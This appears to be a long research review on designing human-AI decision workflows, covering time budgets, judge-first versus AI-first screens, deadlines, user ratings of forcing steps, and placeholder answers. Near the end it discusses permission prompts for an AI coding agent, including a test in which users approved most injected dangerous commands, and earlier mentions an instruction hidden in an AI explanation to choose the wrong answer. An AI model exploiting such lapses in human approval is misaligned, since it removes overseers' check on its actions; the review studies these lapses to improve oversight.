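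The budget moves 225 seconds, five from each confident case. Each second is worth one percentage point of detection, but only if the case contains an error, so the gain is

225 × 0.01 × (error rate on unsure cases − error rate on confident cases).

In the top row, this is 2.25 × (0.40 − 0.133) = 0.6. So even when confidence is fairly informative, the budget raises accuracy on 60 cases by only one percentage point, although it takes no extra time.

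The extra seconds must also be useful. If a user learns nothing more from a case after 25 seconds, the last ten of the 35 are wasted, and even the top row shows no gain. Giving confident cases no time at all is riskier still. Each unsure case would get 80 seconds, but the user would miss all six confident errors and could catch at most six errors, fewer than with an equal split.

### Testing the rule

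In a larger experiment with 479 crowdworkers, Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule on the same kind of student predictions. They trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts, so that people had information it lacked, including how long each student studied. Half of the 40 cases were high-confidence, meaning the AI gave its answer a probability of at least 75%. It was right on 70% of these, 50% of the low-confidence cases and 60% overall. The AI was therefore somewhat overconfident, but it was still right more often when its confidence was high, which is all that a time budget requires.

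Participants worked in five groups. In the groups whose times varied, the time changed only every five cases, because constant switching might itself have hurt accuracy.

| Group | Seconds per case | Right answers, all cases | Right answers when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
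| Time by confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with a label | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The rule alone had almost no effect. When the AI was unsure and wrong, people with 25 seconds were right only about one percentage point more often than people with 17.5 seconds. At a gain of one point per second, the extra 7.5 seconds should have added seven or eight points.

Only the group that also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high" did clearly better on those cases. Wrong advice had made the equal-time group less accurate than people who had no AI, and the group with labels closed a little under a third of that gap. The labels alone may explain the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the timing, because no group had both labels and equal time.

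Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups. The AI was both unsure and wrong on a quarter of the cases, so a gain of seven points on those should have added almost two points overall. The labelled group finished only 0.4 points ahead of the equal-time group, either by chance or because it lost some accuracy on other cases. It was significantly more accurate than the AI alone (60%) but, judging by the averages, no better than people without AI. The group without AI had 25 seconds for every case, and the labelled group matched its accuracy in 30% less time.

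The group with unexplained times agreed with the AI in 84% of high-confidence cases, compared with about 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups, and so rejected more correct advice. Rastogi and colleagues had expected the ten-second limit on these cases to increase agreement. They suspect that people in this group came to distrust the AI because they had the most time to study it on the cases where it was weakest. An exploratory analysis in Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), *Personalising AI Assistance Based on Overreliance Rate in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also indicates that people learn from the help they receive, developing different strategies depending on which kinds of AI assistance they saw earlier.

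On the cases where the AI was confident but wrong, people who worked without AI and had 25 seconds per case were right only 29.8% of the time, so they mostly made the same mistakes as the AI. Allowing less time for these cases therefore probably did little harm in this experiment. It could do much more harm where a specialist can recognize the AI's error, for example when the software confidently classifies an old surgical scar as disease.

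### Other signals for dividing attention

The success of the labelled group suggests telling users when the AI is unsure, without controlling how long they spend on each case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes such a design, called "selective friction". The recommendation is always visible, and a yellow flag appears when the prediction's entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible answers, falls within a chosen range. Users learn beforehand what the flag means, since people often struggle to interpret raw uncertainty figures. They can then decide how much longer to spend on a flagged case.

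This design also assumes that the AI's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. When the AI is confident but wrong, its recommendation is not flagged, and a user who has learned to rely on the flags may examine it less closely than they would without them.

In *Adjust for Trust*, a ten-second pause appeared when a person reported high trust, so its timing depended on the user rather than the AI. It could therefore slow someone down before a confident error. But the experiment had no fixed time budget, so the pauses added time without taking it from other cases.

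A company can also learn from experience where its AI fails. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of human checks among tasks for which an AI supplies predictions. The method needs no prior information about which tasks are difficult. It compares each new human label with the AI's prediction, and the result determines which task gets the next label. It produced estimates as accurate as those from an even division, with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another.

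Those savings are in the number of labels needed to estimate quantities accurately across many tasks, not in the time needed to get each decision right. The principle still applies to time budgets. A firm that later learns which invoices were fraudulent can measure how often its AI errs on each type of invoice and allow more time for the types it gets wrong most often, even if the AI is confident about them.

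### Before the advice or after it?

In a judge-first procedure, the designer also has to divide the time within each case. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, set separate limits on how long people could look at the task before giving their own answer and how long they could weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects.

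Whether people relied more on the AI when they had less time to look depended on the task. People generally kept their first answers, and they usually followed the AI's suggestions less often when they had less time to reconsider.

Rastogi and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI less when they had more time, which seems to contradict this result, but they saw the AI's answer from the start, while Cao and colleagues' participants started from their own. If people adjust gradually away from the answer they start with, more time should move Rastogi and colleagues' participants away from the AI's answer and Cao and colleagues' participants towards it. Cao and colleagues' result could also have a simpler explanation, that people who run out of time to understand a suggestion leave their answer as it is. Time pressure doesn't always reduce reliance, though. In the pathology experiment of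 *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance was slightly higher with time pressure (0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1) than without it (0.49).

A designer who needs to shorten a judge-first procedure might be tempted to cut the time after the advice, because the user has already done the work. The results from Cao and colleagues suggest that this would push users towards underreliance. Take the user from the earlier example who is right 70% of the time alone and has an AI that is right 80% of the time. By accepting 75% of the helpful corrections and 25% of the misleading ones, this user reached 84.5%. If haste halves both rates, accuracy falls to

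70 + 0.375 × 24 − 0.125 × 14 = 77.25%,

which is worse than accepting the AI's answer every time. The loss would be smaller for a user who is better than the AI, because fewer of the corrections would be worth accepting.

Cutting the time before the advice creates a different problem, because a user who has had only a moment to look may record a guess and then stick to it. The effect of looking time varied between tasks, so a designer has to run a trial to find out how long people need to reach an answer they can give reasons for, rather than reuse the time from another task.

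A judge-first screen, unlike an AI-first screen, shows whether the user and the AI disagree, so the time after the advice can depend on whether they do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people already divide their time this way. In their study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion, and could take as long as they liked. When the AI's suggestion matched their own answer, they spent a little over half as long on the final decision as when it didn't, and they changed their answer in only 0.68% of cases.

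Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds. People probably took longer over harder cases, so this doesn't mean that thinking hurt. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, cite other studies in which people spent longer on cases they found difficult without becoming more accurate on them. A time budget that copies how long people choose to spend may therefore allot many seconds to cases they can't solve.

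Disagreement between the user and the AI is a more promising guide to where time should go. If the 70% user and the 80% AI err independently, they disagree in 38% of cases, or about 23 of 60. Suppose the user gets 14 of the 20 seconds per case for the first answer. The remaining 360 seconds allow six seconds of reconsideration per case if spread evenly, or almost 16 seconds per disagreement if reserved for those cases.

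The drawback is that nobody rechecks the errors the user and the AI share. They would agree on about 37 of the 60 cases and both be wrong on three or four of those, more if the same features mislead both. Extra time might not correct many of these errors, because people pay little attention once the AI has confirmed their answer. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in the explanation of one AI suggestion. The suggestion matched the first answer of everyone who saw it, and 87% of them missed the instruction.

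## How much time do these designs add, and do they work under a deadline?

A judge-first screen adds a step to every case, yet in some experiments people finished their cases about as quickly as with an AI-first screen. The table compares the times. The logic puzzle times come from Swaroop and colleagues' 2024 study, the veterinary radiologists' times from Fogliato and colleagues, and the physicians' times from *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier version of Everett and colleagues' trial report. The last row shows the enforced wait in the 2021 meal experiment.

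| Task and design | Time per case with AI-first | Time added | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, judge-first (first experiment, no timers) | 48 s | 17 s | Yes |
| Logic puzzles, judge-first (second experiment, no timers) | 76 s | 3 s | No |
| Logic puzzles, judge-first (second experiment, timers) | 41 s | 14 s | Yes |
| X-rays of dogs, judge-first | – | None detected | No |
| Written medical cases, judge-first | 631 s | 57 s | No |
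| Photographs of meals, enforced wait | – | Up to 30 s | Fixed by the design |

The 17 seconds in the top row made each puzzle about a third longer, while the 57 seconds in the physician trial added only 9%. When the researchers excluded six judge-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. They made this comparison after the trial, and removing people from only one group can make the groups less alike. Still, 57 seconds is the better estimate of the time added per case if some doctors don't follow the instructions, and 92 seconds if they all do. In an hour, an AI-first physician could finish 5.7 such cases, and a judge-first physician 5.2, or 5.0 with full compliance.

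Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice adds little time if people would have studied the case anyway, because they do the same work in a different order. It adds more if early advice would have let them skip some of that work. The veterinary radiologists also seem to have spent little effort reconsidering their answers after seeing the advice, since they rarely changed one. But the experiment included so few radiologists that it could have missed a moderate difference in time.

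An enforced wait of 30 seconds adds less than 30 seconds if the user spends it studying the case and would have done some of that studying anyway. Someone who would have studied the case for 20 seconds before turning to the advice loses 10 seconds, and someone who would have studied it for 30 seconds or more loses none. Someone who would have gone straight to the advice loses all 30. The users who would have thought least therefore lose the most time, which is roughly what the designer intends.

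### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop and colleagues asked crowdworkers to act as doctors and prescribe one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Each screen listed the alien's symptoms and the treatment rules. One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and tranquilizers treated the combination of migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure. Tranquilizers were therefore a correct answer, accounting for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins were also correct, by a different chain of rules, but accounted for only three. The best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and any other 0.

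The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, which gave it an average score of 0.70. Its first two recommendations were always the best medicine, because early mistakes can make people distrust an AI. The AI explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, that participants could easily check against the rules.

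The researchers counted a participant's answer as overreliance if it matched the AI's and was wrong or only second-best. This is broader than the usual measure because it includes second-best medicines, which still earned half a point.

The study used two on-screen timers to create time pressure. One counted down the session. The other gave a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but participants could continue after it ran out. For judge-first participants, the second timer restarted at 20 seconds once they had given a first answer. They therefore had up to 80 recommended seconds per alien, while AI-first participants had 60, which may explain part of the difference in speed between the two groups under pressure.

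In the first experiment, 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with the timers alternately on and off. In the blocks without timers, the AI-first group scored 0.74 on average, took 48 seconds per puzzle and had 51% overreliance. The judge-first group scored 0.75, took 65 seconds and had 37% overreliance. The difference in time was significant, but the paper reports no significant difference in overreliance. With the timers on, both groups took nine seconds less per puzzle, so the gap stayed at 17 seconds.

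People who had worked with the timers kept up their pace after the timers were gone, so the 17-second gap "without timers" comes partly from people who had already learned to hurry. In the second experiment, each of 316 participants worked for a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Group | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 0.66 | 86 | – |
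| AI-first, no timers | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Judge-first, no timers | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No AI, timers | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| AI-first, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Judge-first, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, AI-first and judge-first did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. The timers made AI-first participants 35 seconds faster and judge-first participants 24 seconds faster. They also raised overreliance from 41% to 59% with AI-first, a significant increase, and from 36% to 44% with judge-first, which the researchers call marginal. Hurried participants saved time by relying on advice that was already on the screen, which was harder to do with judge-first. This saving probably accounts for most of the extra time that judging first takes under a deadline.

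The timers reduced accuracy far more for people without AI than for people who had it. But about a fifth of the recruits in both experiments failed the practice puzzles and took no further part, so the results describe people who could solve such puzzles without help. A first answer from someone who can't solve them would be less useful, however much time they had.

### Speed and costly mistakes

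Swaroop and colleagues consider AI-first better under time pressure because people reached similar accuracy in less time. At the average speeds in the second experiment, an AI-first participant would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and score 21.7 points, compared with about 22 aliens and 16.6 points for a judge-first participant.

Points per session are a poor measure of safety, though, because the only penalty for a wrong prescription is not earning a point. Someone who accepted every recommendation after five seconds would treat 240 aliens and score 168 points, far more than anyone who thought about the rules.

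The comparison changes if a bad prescription does harm. In 100 cases, the AI makes 40 flawed recommendations. Under time pressure, AI-first participants followed about 24 of them and judge-first participants about 18. Judging first therefore avoided six flawed prescriptions and took 1,400 extra seconds, or almost four minutes for each one avoided. That is worth the time if the medicine could kill the patient. If only 4% of the recommendations were flawed and people behaved in the same way, avoiding each one would take almost 40 minutes, which can still be justified if the errors are serious enough.

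The calculation overstates the benefit of judge-first, because participants replaced some of the AI's mistakes with other mistakes. If they had replaced all six flawed prescriptions with the best ones, the average score would have risen by three to six points per 100 aliens, depending on how many of the six were wrong and how many were second-best. It rose by about two, which could be due to chance. Some judge-first participants presumably rejected a bad recommendation and then chose badly, or turned down good advice. A hospital would want to know how many dangerous prescriptions remained in total, but the overreliance figure can't show this because it counts second-best medicines along with wrong ones.

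The researchers suggest exploring a possible compromise, which is to show the advice at once on easy cases and ask for a first answer on hard ones. Their experiments give some reason for caution about mixing designs. One group was randomly assigned no AI, AI-first or judge-first for each puzzle. In the second experiment, which had no timers, this group overrelied on advice shown from the start significantly more than people who always had it. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people lean more on help they get less often. They found no such effect under time pressure, perhaps because overreliance was already high.

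Without timers, members of the same group took 60 seconds on AI-first puzzles and 95 on judge-first ones. That gap of 35 seconds compares with three seconds between people who worked with only one design. With timers, the group's gap was 23 seconds. A hospital that switched between the two designs could therefore lose more time on judge-first cases than it would expect from separate trials.

### First answers given in a hurry

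Under a deadline, people may also rush the first answer that a judge-first screen requires. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used judge-first screens throughout, with 302 crowdworkers. Participants decided whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, saw an AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. People working alone get about 55% of these reviews right, and the researchers selected reviews so that the AI was right on half.

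For a third of the reviews, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. Participants took about 20 seconds on average for these reviews and 30 seconds for those without the limit, so many evidently hurried more than the limit required.

Haduong and Smith measured how often people accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. Both rates fell under the time limit in the groups that received explanations. The fall was significant in the group whose explanations came from ChatGPT, which would have explained the opposite answer just as fluently.

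The researchers conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant admitted simply going along with it on the timed reviews. But greater reliance alone would have led people to accept more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. Instead, they accepted correct advice less often and rejected wrong advice less often, which suggests that hurried people became worse at telling the two apart.

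When a wrong answer also cost them 80 cents, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra time may not help people much if they can't tell a fake review from a real one.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that time pressure slightly but significantly increased reliance on an AI in pathology. The figures are nearly identical to those in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, so the two papers may describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate evidence. The measure also combines reliance on good and bad advice, so it can't show whether the increase did harm.

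Cao and colleagues found instead that people usually followed the AI less when they had less time to reconsider. So a deadline may raise or lower reliance on the AI, depending on which stage people cut short.

### Ten minutes or thirty

The puzzles and reviews took about a minute each. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied a longer decision with 393 crowdworkers, who played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the town's water was offering money towards the clean-up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept. They had seven documents of varying reliability as evidence, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder.

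Participants in an untimed pilot study took 20 minutes on average, so the researchers gave some people 10 minutes and others 30. A chatbot that had all the documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Access in the last third resembles the judge-first design, except that participants didn't have to record a decision before the chatbot became available.

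An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a document's trustworthiness. It lost a point for each invention, repetition or writing error. A language model graded the essays, and one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and found good agreement. After writing their essays, participants wrote down the main idea of as many of the seven documents as they could remember, for up to seven points.

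| Chatbot available | Essay, 10 min | Essay, 30 min | Recall, 10 min | Recall, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes to work, participants who had the chatbot early scored 1.94 points higher than those who got it late. That is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (the typical spread between participants' scores), estimated from the paper's standard errors. Participants who had the chatbot throughout scored 1.63 points higher than the late group. Both differences were significant, but neither early nor constant access was significantly better than having no chatbot. The advantage is clearest against the late group, which had the chatbot for only about the last three minutes, and 38% of that group said they had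 made little or no use of it.

With 30 minutes, the order reversed. People who started with the chatbot scored about 1.0 to 1.3 points lower than people who started alone, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, reports this without qualification, but the paper describes it only as a trend because no two groups differed significantly.

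Even so, the harm is probably real. The two groups that started with the chatbot averaged 4.6 and the two that started alone averaged 5.8, a difference of nearly three standard errors. This grouping is based on the pattern in the results, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. But the paper's own test found that the effect of access depended on the time available, and that result was highly significant.

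The comparison between the early and late groups is the most useful one for designing a judge-first procedure. In the 30-minute version, both groups had ten minutes with the chatbot and 20 without it, so only the order differed. The late group scored 5.77 and the early group 4.51. If this difference is real, the early group's 20 minutes alone did not make up for starting with the chatbot's interpretation of the documents.

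What participants wrote, read and remembered supports this. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Participants who started alone made about two more of these arguments with 30 minutes than with 10, while the extra time added hardly any for those who started with the chatbot. While writing, people with constant access opened an average of 2.4 of the seven documents, compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot. With 30 minutes, they also recalled almost one document fewer than people without a chatbot (2.03 against 2.99), a significant difference of about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The lower recall of the group with early access was only marginally significant, and with 10 minutes recall was about equally low in all groups.

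Essays written with late access to the chatbot scored no higher than those written without it, but they were more balanced. Both groups made just over five valid arguments. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without a chatbot, a significant difference. One participant made a decision and wrote an essay before asking the chatbot for the pros and cons, then added the benefits of accepting the offer.

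These results concern the quality of people's reasoning rather than overreliance in the strict sense. In their tests, the researchers never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so participants had little wrong advice to catch. People who started with the chatbot still appear to have thought less about the case. They didn't seem to notice, since their ratings of their own critical thinking did not differ significantly from the other groups' ratings.

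### What a deadline does to each design

With AI-first, people under a deadline can save time by accepting the advice, and their overreliance may rise. The second alien experiment provides the clearest evidence of this. In the first alien experiment, overreliance with AI-first was 56% with timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The time limit in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments also made little difference. People may already accept so much advice without a deadline that hurrying them changes little.

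Judge-first works under moderate time pressure, at least on the alien puzzles, where it kept overreliance lower than AI-first. It fails if the deadline leaves too little time to form a real first answer or to read the advice afterwards. The hotel reviews show that people can rush through both steps, and in the 10-minute essays the advice came too late to use. When urgent work doesn't allow enough time for both, early advice is probably better, though the evidence that the better order changes with the length of the deadline comes from a single study with one essay topic.

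None of these experiments tested an enforced wait under a deadline, but a rough calculation suggests that one could substantially reduce the number of cases people complete. AI-first participants with timers took 41 seconds per alien. If they sat idle through a 30-second wait, they would take 71 seconds per alien and treat 17 in 20 minutes instead of 29. But if they normally spent 25 of the 41 seconds studying the rules before turning to the advice, and did that during the wait instead, they would lose only five seconds per alien and treat 26. The wait therefore adds little time for people who use it to study the rules, though they may still resent it under a deadline.

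Swaroop and colleagues name advice on demand as a design that still needs testing under time pressure. A click takes almost no time, so hurried users would probably open the advice at once, as if the design were AI-first. A time budget is designed for work with a deadline. It can keep users from rushing difficult cases, but only if the designer knows which cases are difficult.

Zhi and colleagues propose software that asks users how much time they have, then encourages them to work alone first if they have plenty and helps immediately if they don't. Users would have to estimate their time correctly, and anyone who wanted the answer right away could claim to be in a hurry. Zhi told Fu that she next wants to study AI use in real work, such as recruiters' hiring decisions, where a mistake has more serious consequences than a crowdworker losing a bonus.

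## Why do users dislike slower workflows, and does the dislike matter?

At work, unlike in most experiments, people can often switch off a step that annoys them or stop using the software. Designers therefore worry that the steps that prevent the most errors are also the ones people like least, a trade-off that writers often attribute to the 2021 meal experiment. Communications of the ACM reports that participants disliked the forcing designs, and Ghosh and colleagues write that people often found the most effective ones frustrating. The experiment's ratings are much milder than these descriptions suggest.

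### The ratings in the meal experiment

After each block of questions, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "I found this task difficult" | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
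| "The system was complex" | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only complexity ratings differed significantly between the forcing and plain designs, by about a third of a point. Forcing did not make the task feel harder, and people liked the forcing designs significantly more than working without AI. Ratings of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that people liked the strictest one least. The questionnaire did not ask about frustration.

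A modest loss of trust is still possible. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust of roughly zero to 0.4 points in favour of the plain designs.

Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off between liking and performance mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted and preferred the system more identified fewer of the right ingredients when the AI was wrong, while those who thought the task was difficult identified more. The researchers had predicted that liking would correlate negatively with performance on wrong advice, and they conclude that people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

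But a correlation between people's ratings and their scores can arise even if everyone likes both designs equally. In this invented example, half the users are careful and half are casual:

| | Plain design | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|
| Careful users | Catch 40% of errors, rate the system 3 | Catch 60%, rate it 3 |
| Casual users | Catch 10%, rate it 4 | Catch 20%, rate it 4 |

With equal numbers of people in each combination of design and user type, the correlation between ratings and errors caught is about −0.9. This correlation comes entirely from the difference between careful and casual users. Forcing helps everyone catch more errors, and the average rating is 3.5 for both designs.

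One result from the experiment suggests that something like this happened. People who liked the system more also found fewer of the right ingredients when the AI was right. If they had done badly when the AI was wrong only because they liked it and followed its advice, they should have done well when it was right. It seems more likely that people who were worse at the task, or paid less attention to it, liked the system more.

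Cause and effect may also run the other way, with participants trusting the AI less because they caught its errors. They gave their ratings after finishing a block, and someone who had noticed that the AI kept missing the rice had good reason to trust it less. If so, a designer should welcome the low trust.

A better test would compare the same person's ratings and errors under a plain design and a forcing design. Every participant used two designs, so some must have used one of each, but the published correlations don't separate changes within a person from differences between people.

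On average, only participants with an above-median need for cognition rated forcing lower than the plain designs. Their trust was 3.89 with the plain designs and 3.56 with forcing, and their preference was 3.75 and 3.44, both significant differences. In the other half, trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design, and preference was slightly higher with forcing (3.86 against 3.73), which could be chance. The paper doesn't directly test whether the two halves reacted differently, though its figures imply that their reactions differed by about two standard errors for preference.

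The dislike came from people who enjoy thinking, which is odd if people dislike forcing because it makes them think. Perhaps they were already examining the meals and the extra step mostly got in their way, but the questionnaire didn't ask for reasons.

### Radiologists who found the AI less useful

The veterinary radiologists of Fogliato and colleagues give better evidence of dislike, because each group worked with only one order and the groups' ratings differed by more. After every X-ray, the radiologists said whether the AI's advice had been useful. The AI-first group said yes for 36% of the images and the judge-first group for 17%. At the end, they rated several statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral:

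| | AI-first | Judge-first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved my accuracy | 4.4 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| The AI increased my confidence | 4.3 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| The AI increased my speed | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| I would use such a tool in my daily work | 4.2 | 3.2 | Not significant |

The study had only 19 radiologists, so even rating gaps of more than a point are uncertain, and the difference in usefulness (p = 0.11) just missed the study's 10% threshold. However, the differences were in the same direction for all of the ratings. The AI-first group was not enthusiastic either, with average ratings close to neutral.

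The judge-first radiologists' low rating for speed makes sense even though the two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. They were rating the AI, and its advice came too late to make them faster. They may also have had a low opinion of its usefulness because they hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the advice. If so, their low opinion was a result of their reluctance to revise, not the cause of it.

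Some complaints were unrelated to the order. Radiologists in both groups found it tiresome to search for something the AI had wrongly flagged, and those reluctant to use the tool in future said it didn't fit into their working routine. One wanted the AI to put its findings into a report that the radiologist could edit. That would save typing, but it is an AI-first workflow, because the AI's opinion would already be in the document the radiologist has to sign.

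### Physicians who liked both orders

In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, 96% of the AI-first physicians and 98% of the judge-first physicians enjoyed working with the chatbot. Nearly all would use it in their daily jobs (96% and 95%), and nearly all said its recommendations had increased their confidence (96% and 97%).

When almost everyone agrees with a statement, it can't reveal much difference between two groups. The published shares also combine mild and strong agreement. So the survey shows that judging first did not put these physicians off, but one order could still have been noticeably more pleasant than the other.

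Several things could explain why the physicians were so much happier than the radiologists. The chatbot gave the physicians arguments in response to their first answer, while the radiologists got only a percentage and sometimes a triangle. The physicians also had only a few diagnoses to reconsider in each case, compared with the radiologists' 33 findings per image.

The participants also differed. The physicians had volunteered for a study of AI and received $100 or $199 for an hour, and most already used generative AI at least monthly. Everett and colleagues warn that such people probably liked the technology beforehand. The radiologists worked for the company considering the tool, so they were rating something they might soon use in their own jobs. Neither study can show how much each of these differences mattered.

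No one in either study tried both orders, so their ratings were not comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues did collect comparisons, in interviews with 12 people who reviewed AI writing plans with no questions, with questions about the plan's assumptions, and with "what if" questions. Six preferred the assumption questions overall, four preferred the "what if" questions, and only one preferred no questions. Two of the 12 said they would want no questions in everyday tools. A researcher was listening to them work, which may have made them politer about the extra step, but their answers don't suggest that users resent every interruption.

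A favourable rating doesn't show that a step works. In the main experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the group that answered both sets of questions found them the most helpful. Yet none of the groups with questions overrelied significantly less than the group without any, and a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants reversed the ranking on accuracy. Buçinca and colleagues cite a case from education in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, but did better on tests after more demanding ones. People's opinions of a step are therefore a poor guide to whether it prevents errors, though they may be a better guide to whether people will keep using it.

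### Clicking through confirmations

People who can't remove an annoying step may stop paying attention to it. This has long been a problem with hospital drug alerts and browser security warnings, and it now affects coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands on a user's computer. The AI company Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

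If 97% of commands are harmless, a user who read every one carefully would still approve 97%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To find out whether people were reading, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

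The drop is consistent with habituation, but the post doesn't specify whether the number of requests a tester saw before the dangerous one was randomized. If it wasn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so an independent replication would be valuable. But even the early rate of 17% is very low, and habituation within the session can't explain it.

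The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically. Plans come up far less often than permission requests and give users something to have an opinion about. A rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error, since they may just want something different. Still, the contrast suggests that people keep paying attention to rare, substantial steps but lose interest in ones that interrupt them dozens of times a day with nothing to decide.

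Users can satisfy a permission request with a single click, so it is a much weaker forcing step than a screen that requires their own judgment first. The figures are therefore better evidence about locked accept buttons and confirmation boxes than about designs that require an answer.

### Placeholder answers

In a judge-first design, users can click through by entering any answer just to see the advice. The published experiments show little sign of this, but they weren't well suited to detecting it. Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who answered at random. Six of the 43 judge-first physicians didn't follow the instructions, but they left their answers out of the message to the AI or continued an old conversation, which doesn't mean their answers were careless. Ghosh and colleagues' participants explored more steps of the plan than required, but they could earn a bonus for good feedback.

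The radiologists could skip the first judgment most easily, because every finding on their screen started at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and they could reveal the AI's advice without entering anything. About three-quarters of the likelihoods across both groups stayed at 0%, and Fogliato and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists meant this or were saving time. The radiologists probably meant most of the zeros, since 93% of the findings were absent. The judge-first radiologists also often spent little time on an image after the advice appeared, so they must have done most of their work before it.

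An employer can estimate the share of placeholders from the accuracy of first answers. Suppose people who really try are right with probability *h*, each question has *k* options, and placeholders are random. If a share *f* of first answers is right, the share of placeholders is

*q* = (*h* − *f*)/(*h* − 1/*k*).

If staff were right on 70% of two-option cases before the AI arrived, and only 62% of their first answers are right now, then *q*, the share of first answers that are guesses, is 0.08/0.20, or 40%. This assumes the cases have not become harder. Staff who always pick the same option can be right more or less often than chance, so it also helps to look for very fast or repetitive answers.

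Placeholder answers also distort the records that make judge-first workflows attractive to employers. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user picks one of two answers at random and then accepts the AI's advice. In 40% of cases, the log will show a wrong first answer and a right final one, as if the AI had corrected a mistake. A user who tried each case, was right 70% of the time, and then always accepted the advice would show such corrections in only 24% of cases. The log would therefore make the AI look more helpful to users who put in less thought.

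### Abandonment

Claude Code users have also acted on their dislike by changing their settings. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run the agent in a mode that skips all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips all requests. These figures are stronger evidence than ratings because they record what people did in their own work. Some of these choices may have been sensible, for instance on a machine that held nothing valuable.

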